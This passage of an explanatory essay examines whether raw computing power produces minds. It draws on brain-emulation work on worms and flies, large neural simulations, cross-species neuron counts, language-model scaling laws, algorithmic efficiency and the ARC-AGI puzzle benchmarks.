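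Their second answer is that two systems could have the same causal organization while only one had anything at stake. They say hunger matters to an animal because it has to keep itself alive, but nothing matters to a robot with the same causal organization. They support this with work by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that the way organisms produce their own parts can't be reduced to mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto call Rosen's claim a proven mathematical result, but Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho disputed his central proof in 2006, and his student Aloisius Louie defended it. Even a valid proof that organisms aren't mechanisms wouldn't show that consciousness depends on what makes organisms different from mechanisms.

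Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify which simulations would have the organization that matters. They describe a tiny system with two internal on-off variables, *x* and *y*, an input *u*, and *x* as its output. At each step:

new *x* = old *y*

new *y* = 1 if old *x* and *u* differ, and 0 if they are the same

A computer with one memory cell for *x* and another for *y* can follow these rules. A table that lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs can also follow them, in a sense, and it gives the same outputs as the computer. But if an experimenter flips *y* in the computer, the later outputs change as the rules require. The experimenter can't make the same change to the table, because no part of it does the job of *y*. Kanai and Ma count the computer as realizing the system's organization, and say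 that the table only matches its behaviour.

The table would also be enormous. The computer needs two bits to store its state, while a table covering 100 steps needs an entry for each of 2¹⁰⁰ input histories. Block used a similar machine in 1981 to object to judging intelligence by behaviour. His machine stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length, so it could pass Turing's test by looking up its answers. Kanai and Ma can agree with Block that this machine has no mind and still hold that an emulation might have one.

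They conclude that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal organization, then a simulation that really has this organization is conscious too, and Searle's comparison with digestion fails. They don't claim to have shown that consciousness does depend on this organization, or that any existing computer has it. Even if an emulation met all their conditions, Bishop and Nasuto could agree about what every memory cell did and still deny that the emulation understood anything.

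## What simulated nervous systems reproduce

Chalmers's emulation argument assumes that people will be able to emulate a brain before long. Small animals offer a way to test how far computing power advances that goal, because computers have been fast enough to run some of their nervous systems for decades. If enough computing power made emulation possible with ordinary further effort, somebody should have emulated these animals by now.

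### The worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and an adult hermaphrodite has 302 nerve cells. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes the animal as a standard choice for linking the structure of a nervous system to behaviour. In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram, or connectome. It shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells) and 2,000 connections to muscles. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced the cells with coloured pens on printed microscope images, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

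Computing power stopped being the obstacle to simulating the worm long ago. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple simulation of one mouse nerve cell takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. At the higher figure, the worm's 302 nerve cells would need about 1.2 billion FLOP/s, which desktop computers reached around 2000. More detailed simulations need more computation, but consumer hardware can still easily run them for the worm.

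Simulated worms can crawl, and at least one can find its way to food. OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, simulated both the nerve cells and the body. Signals went from the cells to the body but not back, so the worm moved without sensing the result. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues added the return signals in BAAIWorm, which simulates 136 of the nerve cells and 96 muscles and zigzags towards an attractive substance much as a real worm does. No simulation comes close to reproducing everything a real worm does, which also includes changing its search pattern when food runs out, looking for a temperature it likes, sleeping, and learning to avoid smells that came with harm.

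One reason is that the wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation needs. It shows that one cell has a synapse onto another, but not how strong the synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) takes the relative strengths of the gap junctions from published data. For chemical synapses, it uses the diagram only to determine which ones exist, and infers their strength and sign from recordings of activity. BAAIWorm's builders also adjusted its synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings. That resemblance is weak evidence that the synapses are right, because many different combinations of strengths can produce much the same activity.

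Worms also send signals that the diagram doesn't show. They have more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can act on cells some distance away. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual nerve cells in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often didn't take the routes expected from the wiring, because some travel outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues say no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

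More recordings would help, but nobody has recorded even 90% of the worm's nerve cells at once. One large collection covers about 150 cells in each of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two images a second. Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms that could predict a worm's activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. For the type of network that improved most with more data, each doubling of the data cut the error by about 36%. If that trend continued, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

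The worm is decent evidence against the claim that enough processing power brings about a mind. People have had its wiring diagram for forty years and fast enough computers for about twenty-five, but they still have no emulation. The evidence would be stronger if more people had tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and a large coordinated project might get much further. The worm is not evidence against the claim that processing power is "enough to run" a mind, because nobody has been able to give a computer the right numbers.

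### The fruit fly

Knowing only the wiring has been more useful in the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 nerve cells and over 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into about the simplest working model they could. Each simulated cell adds up the signals it receives, while its charge gradually leaks away. If the charge reaches a threshold, the cell fires and starts again. All the cells have the same threshold and timing. When one fires, it changes the voltage of the next by

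change in voltage = ± number of synapses between them × *W*

The sign depends on which chemical the first cell probably releases. *W*, the effect of a single synapse, was the only number the researchers adjusted. They chose it so that a strong signal from the sugar-sensing cells would make a particular motor neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. This neuron helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed.

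With the real wiring, activating the sugar-sensing cells made the motor neuron fire in every run. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The behaviour therefore came from this fly's wiring, not just from the network's size.

They also compared the model with living flies, using light to activate 106 cell types one at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 wouldn't, but 4 did. That made it right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always guessing "no" would have been right 87% of the time. It would have missed all 14 types that cause extension, though, and the model found 10 of them. The model also correctly predicted that a poorly understood group of taste cells would discourage feeding but wouldn't stop a fly from feeding when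 it tasted strong sugar.

The model's mistakes also show what it leaves out. Activating a type of cell called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it has no such effect in the model. Phantom probably inhibits a second cell that would otherwise inhibit feeding, but every cell in the model is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to switch off. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, and when they blocked a gene needed to process these in the Usnea cells, the flies behaved as if the cells had been silenced. Both are ordinary gaps in a simplified model, and a better one could include background activity and neuropeptides.

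Training can fill some gaps in the data without new measurements. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of about 45,000 cells in the fly's visual system. They kept the measured wiring and adjusted unknown quantities, such as the strength of each type of synapse, until the network could detect motion in film clips. Its cells then responded to motion much as the corresponding cells in real flies do, even though the researchers had not fitted the model to recordings of neural activity. This worked because they had a good idea of what the circuit was for, so it would be harder to do with a part of the brain whose function is unknown.

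### A fly with a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, whose team includes Philip Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly body controlled by Shiu's brain model. Dust or sugar in the virtual world activates the matching sensory cells in the model. The program runs the model for 15 milliseconds, reads the activity of a few output cells, and turns it into commands such as "go forward" or "groom". The body carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. The company chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. It calls the activity in the visual system "somewhat decorative" because that activity barely affects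 what the fly does.

The body comes from another project, and its controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a short script could produce almost the same video by making the fly groom if there's dust, feed if there's sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, says a proper test would check whether activity inside the simulated brain matches that of a real one. The shuffling test from 2024 would be another good check, because if a fly with scrambled wiring foraged and groomed just as well, the connectome would be contributing very little.

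A newer connectome covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings, and people have used it to make virtual flies play video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines how these demonstrations worked. Beat Saber is a game about hitting blocks in time to music, and the developer of that demonstration admitted that the fly had been overtrained on a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome may produce most of the behavior. Mineault concludes that getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem.

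The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A mouse has about 500 times as many nerve cells as a fly, and nobody has a complete map of them.

### From mouse cortex to human scale

The largest piece of mouse brain mapped synapse by synapse is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 of the animal's 70 million nerve cells. Researchers simulating larger networks therefore have to fill in most of the connections from statistics, brain scans or general knowledge of anatomy. They have used supercomputers to run such simulations of a human-sized cerebellum (Hiroshi Yamaura and colleagues, 2020), a network with as many cells as a human brain (Wenlian Lu and colleagues, 2024) and a whole mouse cortex (Rin Kuriyama and colleagues, 2025).

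| Simulation | Nerve cells | Synapses | Hardware | Computing time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | about 32 seconds |
| Human-sized cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | K supercomputer | nearly 10 minutes |
| Human-sized brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 1 to 2 minutes |

The simulated mouse cortex has the most detailed cells of the three, each divided into many compartments, but it has no body to control and doesn't learn. It mainly shows that a computer can simulate that many detailed cells at once.

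Lu and colleagues used scans of a living person to estimate how strongly brain regions are connected. They then adjusted the network until its activity closely matched the person's resting brain scans, and also tested it on a visual task. But these scans measure blood flow, and each point in them averages the activity of a huge number of cells over seconds. A network can match such averages without any of its cells doing what the person's cells do. The network also had fewer than half as many synapses as the lowest usual estimate for a human brain. Nobody claimed that it could hold a conversation or learn a job. If brain-sized amounts of processing produced intelligence regardless of how the cells were connected, the network should have shown some intelligence.

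Memory and the connections between chips are bigger hardware problems than arithmetic speed at these scales. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a simple simulation of a whole mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single top graphics chip can provide. But it also needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and such a chip has 288 gigabytes. The simulation therefore needs at least four to eight chips, which must exchange signals fast enough to keep up. If a human cell takes no more computing power and memory to simulate than a mouse cell, a human brain would need up to about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. The largest supercomputers have that much of both, but their connections may not be fast enough.

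Data is a much bigger problem. Microscope images detailed enough to map a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, roughly a million times the memory needed to run the simulation. People would then have to find and correct the tracing errors. Even a perfect map wouldn't show how each cell behaves, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way of recording all 70 million cells at once. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so. They think researchers will have to learn to predict what a cell does from its shape and chemistry, by studying worms, fish and flies in which they can measure everything. Landgrebe and Smith would expect this to fail, since they think nobody can get an adequate model. Nobody yet has enough measurements from even one animal to test this.

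### The microprocessor

More measurements might not help. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) on a system that was already fully understood, the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that powered early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had photographed one, worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected, and written a simulation that could run the original software. Jonas and Kording ran three games on the simulation, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a kind of behaviour. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain.

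Jonas and Kording then applied standard methods from neuroscience, such as damaging a part to see what goes wrong. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. The chip has no transistors dedicated to *Donkey Kong*, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that it does. A transistor may just help with a basic operation that the other games don't need. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as cells in the visual cortex respond to light, though these transistors have no direct role in vision or brightness. Some methods picked up real features, such as the clock signal that synchronizes the chip's operations, but none came close to explaining how the chip works.

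A brain is very different from a 6502. Most brains can lose a cell without any noticeable effect, for example, while nearly half of the chip's transistors were essential. But the experiment shows that people can fail to explain a system even when it is certainly a computer and they have all the data. So when neuroscientists can't explain how a brain produces some behaviour, that isn't evidence that the brain does something other than compute.

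The experiment also bears on emulation, because the simulated chip played the games correctly. Its builders needed only the wiring and an accurate account of what a single transistor does, not a theory of *Donkey Kong*. Worm researchers have the wiring but know the electrical behaviour of only some of the cells, and less about the synapses and neuropeptides.

Missing data is therefore the most natural explanation of why simulated worms do so little. A computer can simulate the chemical signals by calculating how molecules spread and bind to cells. Someone could still hold that a simulation will always leave out something else that matters to behaviour and can't be computed.

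A thorough experiment on the worm could distinguish between the two explanations. In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed measuring how every nerve cell in the worm responds to its inputs, by activating the cells systematically over thousands of hours of experiments. Researchers could then build a simulation from these measurements, include the neuropeptides and the body, and test it in situations they hadn't used to build it. Because real worms vary, the standard would be to predict a worm's behaviour about as well as other worms with the same history do. If the simulation met that standard, missing data would have been the whole problem, at least for worms. If it stopped improving well short of the standard however much data the researchers added, they would have reason to look for another cause.

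Even then, what's missing might be an ordinary process that nobody had thought to measure. To narrow it down, researchers could replace single cells with artificial ones, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, and see which replacements failed. Attila Szücs and colleagues did something similar in 2000 with the small group of nerve cells that drives part of a lobster's stomach. When they connected an electronic neuron to cells that had lost their normal rhythm, the rhythm came back.

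## Whether capability follows computing power

Nobody has emulated an animal yet, but brains and computers already come in many sizes, so we can check whether the ones with more processing power can do more. If hardware matters most, a big brain should usually outperform a small one even when their designs differ, but if the program matters most, a small brain or computer with a better design should often outperform a bigger one.

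### Counting nerve cells

Nobody knows how many operations a second an elephant's brain performs, so people who compare species usually count nerve cells. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a fast way to count them. A researcher grinds up a piece of brain in detergent, which breaks the cells apart but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid. She stirs the liquid until it's uniform, counts the nuclei in a few small samples, and uses an antibody to find what share came from nerve cells.

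| Animal | Brain mass | Nerve cells in the brain | Nerve cells in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 0.6 kg | 33 billion | 8–9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.4 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | no count | 37 billion or about 3 billion (disputed) |

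(The whole-brain figures for the two apes are estimates given in *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*.)

Elephants have three times as many nerve cells as people, but in *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found that 97.5% of these cells are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The researchers suggest that the extra cells may serve the elephant's senses and movements. People have about three times as many nerve cells in the cortex as elephants do, so anyone who thinks that processing power brings intelligence can argue that only the cortex counts.

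Estimates differ on whether people also have more nerve cells in the cortex than whales do. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues examined ten pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They counted cells in thin sections of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, and scaled up to its whole volume. This gave an average of 37.2 billion nerve cells, almost twice the human number. They concluded that the number of cells in the neocortex can't explain why people are cleverer than whales.

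Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, think that such counts are far too high. They ground up half of a minke whale's brain, with the cortex in 148 separate blocks, and estimated 3.2 billion cortical cells for the whole animal, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier count from thin sections. They attribute the high counts to small samples. Mortensen and colleagues counted only about 200 nerve cells per whale, so each counted cell represented nearly 190 million.

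This doesn't quite settle the matter. Small samples should make the results scatter, but all ten pilot whales came out between 29 and 46 billion cortical cells, so if those counts are too high, something else must also have pushed them all upwards. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues examined only one whale, a minke, and predicted the pilot whale's figure of about 3 billion from related animals. Still, the minke fits the pattern they found in dozens of other mammals, while a pilot whale with 37 billion cortical cells would be a huge exception.

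Human neuron counts are less certain than people usually assume. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true total for the whole brain could be from 61 to 99 billion. Three studies of the human cortex described in *The uniqueness of the human brain* found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. At the lowest average, humans have only slightly more cortical neurons than gorillas.

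### A scaled-up primate brain

In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel proposes an explanation for why people outdo animals with bigger brains. When one rodent species has ten times as many nerve cells as another, its brain is about 35 times as heavy, because the cells are larger too. In primates, ten times as many cells make a brain only 10 or 11 times as heavy. A large primate brain therefore holds far more cells than a brain of the same size in most other mammals. She argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up, remarkable for its number of cells.

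If she's right, people got their abilities mainly by having more of what chimpanzees have. That would support Moravec's side, at least among animals with similar brains. The chapter also reports that gorillas outperform capuchin monkeys, even though capuchins have larger brains for their body size, so absolute brain size seems to matter.

But the popular estimates of the brain's processing power count spikes crossing synapses. According to the same chapter, the few available measurements suggest that synapses are about equally dense in all species. If so, an elephant has roughly three times as many synapses as a person, and its brain performs more operations a second unless its synapses carry fewer spikes. People rank first only if we count cells in the cortex and the high counts for whales are wrong. Someone who chooses that measure because it puts people first can't use the ranking as evidence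 that processing power brings intelligence.

Birds make the choice of measure harder. Olkowicz and colleagues reported in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many nerve cells as primates with brains of the same mass. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (2022), Ströckens, Neves and colleagues compared crows and rooks with ostriches, whose brains are much larger. Each half of the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, had over 300 million nerve cells in the crows and rooks and about 200 million in the ostriches. In the areas that combine information rather than handle the senses or movement directly, the crows and rooks had twice as many nerve cells as the ostriches. Since ostriches aren't known for being intelligent, this fits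 the idea that the number of nerve cells matters more than brain size.

A crow has only about a tenth as many cells in its pallium as a chimpanzee has in its cortex, but Ströckens and colleagues say the crow family matches apes and monkeys in tool use, planning and several other skills. In one test, an animal has to get food from a transparent tube by reaching through an open end instead of grabbing at the food and hitting the side. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ravens and chimpanzees both succeeded every time. Jackdaws did better than gorillas or bonobos, whose brains are at least 70 times as large.

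The self-control test used in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* can't show which of two species is more intelligent if both pass it every time, and it may not measure self-control very well. Parrots passed only 45% of the time, against 96% for the crow family, though their brains are similar in size and in how densely the cells are packed. Counts of nerve cells didn't predict this difference.

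Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) raise a more general objection in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, where they argue against Herculano-Houzel's suggestion that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had enough nerve cells to think somewhat like a monkey. They point out that in birds and mammals the number of nerve cells rises with body mass, so a large animal can have many without being especially clever. They add that some fish with tiny brains share various abilities with apes and monkeys.

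All these comparisons have a basic weakness, because species differ in wiring, bodies and upbringing as well as processing power. People also differ from chimpanzees in the knowledge they inherit from earlier generations. Human brains were about as large 100,000 years ago as they are now, but nobody then could write or do long division. If intelligence means being able to do what people can do, it has increased enormously with little change in brain size. Brain size also explains little of the difference in intelligence between individuals. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ.

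### Scaling laws

With machines, researchers can keep the design fixed and change only the size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. The results closely followed a formula, which people call a scaling law:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*⁰·³⁴ + 410.7 / *D*⁰·²⁸

*N* is how many adjustable numbers the network has, and *D* is how many pieces of words it trains on. *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the correct piece a probability of about 14%. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain however good the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. (Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reanalysed the data in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, but a formula of the same form.)

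Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, so a developer can use extra computing power for a larger network, more text, or both. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 300 billion pieces of text, which took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion pieces, which took about 6 × 10²³. The loss formula gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla also did better on most tests. It did better with nearly the same amount of computation because the researchers had learned, through hundreds of training runs, how to divide computation between network size and text.

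Extra computation brings smaller and smaller improvements. Making both *N* and *D* ten times as large takes a hundred times the computation but only halves the gap between Chinchilla's loss and 1.69. The improvement is steady, though, and developers can forecast it before training. This predictability is the best evidence that some kind of performance follows computing power.

A forecast of a model's loss doesn't show what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all sorts of text, and a model could learn to add without changing it much. The second-largest version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right. The largest, about 13 times its size, got 80%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps partly reflect how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has four digits, and the chance of getting each one right rises from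 56% to 95%. The chance of getting all four right then rises from 0.56⁴, or about 10%, to 0.95⁴, or about 81%. So the underlying skill may improve gradually, but nobody could work out from the loss alone how large a model must be to add reliably.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a less mathematical example. GPT-2 and GPT-4 were asked which system of the human body goes with the terms "gas exchange", "diaphragm" and "inhale". GPT-2 defined the terms, and its definition of the diaphragm was wrong. GPT-4, which was trained with about 11,000 times as much compute, named the respiratory system.

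### Past a human lifetime

GPT-4's training took about twenty times the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime on Carlsmith's estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Carlsmith treats figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as plausible for the brain, so the number of lifetimes varies a great deal:

| Model | Lifetimes if a brain does 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
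|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

GPT-4 may have been trained with less computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, but Grok 4 was trained with at least that much unless the brain performs more than 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Grok 4 could do many things better than most people, but it couldn't do everything that an ordinary adult can. A lifetime's worth of computation is therefore probably not enough to produce human-level intelligence with the training methods of 2025.

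The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because some of those 500 lifetimes went into learning medicine, law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which nobody learns in one lifetime. It also ignores the head start that people get from evolution, though the models haven't needed to repeat all of evolution's computation. Grok 4's training took less than a hundred-trillionth of the 10⁴¹ FLOP in the evolution anchor.

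*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that people learn very roughly 100,000 times as efficiently as language models. It assumes that a model would need 10²⁹ FLOP to be as capable as a person, and divides that by 10²⁴. The estimate depends on that assumption. If a model matched people after 10²⁷ FLOP, people would be 1,000 times as efficient.

The amount of computing used in training doesn't count against the claim that human-level processing power is enough to run a human-level mind, because training is the process of finding a program and the claim is only about running one.

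### What a child hears

People also learn language from far less material than language models do. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion pieces of words, roughly 100,000 times as much language as a thirteen-year-old has heard. Hoffmann's formula predicts that a model trained on 100 million pieces, roughly the child's amount, would have a loss above 4 however large the network was, so it would typically give the correct next piece a probability of less than 2%. With 15 trillion pieces, a large enough network could reach about 17%. Although the formula wasn't meant for so little text, the training method it describes is plainly different from the way children learn.

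Better methods can narrow the gap. In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues held the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. The best entry scored close to people on a test of which sentences are grammatical. It trained on its text hundreds of times, making up for some of the missing data with extra computation. But a thirteen-year-old can do much more with language than recognize grammatical sentences.

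The computer scientist Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, several times as much data as in a language model's training text. This may help explain how children understand the physical world so early. It is less helpful in explaining how they learn to talk, because children born blind also learn to talk.

The amount of available text limits what more hardware can do. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text written by people, only 20 times as much as Llama 3.1 had already used. In the formula, a larger network does not reduce the loss caused by too little text. Developers can get around this to some extent by having models practise on problems with checkable answers, or by training them on text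 that other models have written. Both methods use computation, so more hardware can produce some of the missing data, but only where there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

### Dividing the credit

Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that less computation is needed to reach the same level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, whose image-recognition study Cotra relied on, found that a 2019 program could match the best 2012 program with 44 times less training compute. Efficiency rose faster for language models. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 3 each year. In a December 2025 paper, Epoch AI estimated the factor at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50.

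The range is so wide partly because companies rarely say how much computation they used or which improvements they made. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, measured progress also varies about tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the ways to reduce computation, and hard ones.

This uncertainty also affects how much of the growth can be credited to hardware. If efficiency improves 3 times a year, hardware's share is slightly more than half; if it improves 6 times, the share falls to about 42%. Across Epoch AI's range, the share could be anywhere from a quarter to all of the growth. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 gives a share similar to the middle estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, with better training methods and later refinements included, GPT-4's computation was worth close to ten million times GPT-2's. The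 raw increase in computation was about ten thousand times, which accounts for four of the seven factors of ten.

Calculations like these assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025. Ho had estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but they could explain less than a hundredfold gain by testing individual improvements on small models and adding others from published research. Most of the rest seemed to come from the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation used, from slight in small projects to substantial in very large ones.

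If that's right, part of the credit can't be divided, because the transformer would have been a modest improvement without huge computers, and those computers would have achieved much less without it. A roughly even split is still a reasonable summary of the growth in the early 2020s. Moravec's view explains why progress came when it did, and the opposing view explains why the extra computation was worth buying.

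GPT-5 illustrates how hard it is to separate the effects of better programs from those of more computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, yet GPT-5 did better on most tests. OpenAI put more effort into training GPT-5 to reason after it had learned to predict text. This supports the view that the program matters most, but reasoning at length also shifts some of the computation from training to answering. Andy Jones measured this kind of exchange in 2021 with programs that played a simple board game, and found that ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. Estimates of GPT-5's training compute also leave out the experiments OpenAI ran to work out how to train it.

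## Whether machines cope with what is new to them

Scaling laws describe how well a model does on the kind of material it trained on, so they can't settle whether anyone can model human flexibility. If nobody can, machines should keep failing at tasks that are really new to them, however much computing power they have. Several tests now bear on this prediction.

### Puzzles that resist memorizing

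A model trained on much of the internet may have already seen the answer to almost any published question. Chollet tried to get around this in 2019 with a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to accompany his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically has two to six pairs, with up to ten colours and grids of at most 30 by 30 cells.

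Here is a made-up puzzle, much smaller than the real ones, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
. . .     . . .       . . B     . . .       . R .     ? ? ?
R . .  →  . . .       . . .  →  . . .       . B .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     R . .       . . .     . . B       . . .     ? ? ?
```

Example 1 fits the rule "move everything down one row". But the blue cell in Example 2 moves down two rows, so a better guess is that coloured cells fall to the bottom. Neither example has two cells in one column, but most people would still put blue at the bottom of the test grid and red on top of it, because they expect solid things not to pass through each other. Chollet lets the puzzles depend on basic expectations like this one, about objects, space and small numbers, but not on language or facts.

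Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one is little help with the next. Guessing is hopeless too, since there are 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour a full-sized grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others hidden for scoring. To test a company's model, it has to send puzzles to the company's computers, so those puzzles aren't perfectly hidden. ARC Prize calls that set "semi-private" and keeps a separate private set for competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a competition on the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, and that the best of them solved 24% of the private set.

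Developers can also train a system on the type of puzzle without seeing the hidden ones. Cognizant trained a small network, with 75 million adjustable numbers, only on ARC puzzles and variations of them. This took a little over four hours on one H100 chip, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the lifetime anchor. The network scored about 76% on a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's definition, much of the credit for the 76% belongs to the developers, who had built the network around the structure of the puzzles' grids.

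### The record since 2025

OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Chollet and colleagues say the main theme of 2025 was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a program for a particular puzzle, gets feedback on it, and improves it. On the made-up puzzle above, such a system might try "move down one row" and, when that fails on Example 2, try "fall to the bottom". Like Levin's search, this uses computation to produce candidate programs, but training makes the candidates far better than those of a blind search.

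In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games. It also explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline:

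score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

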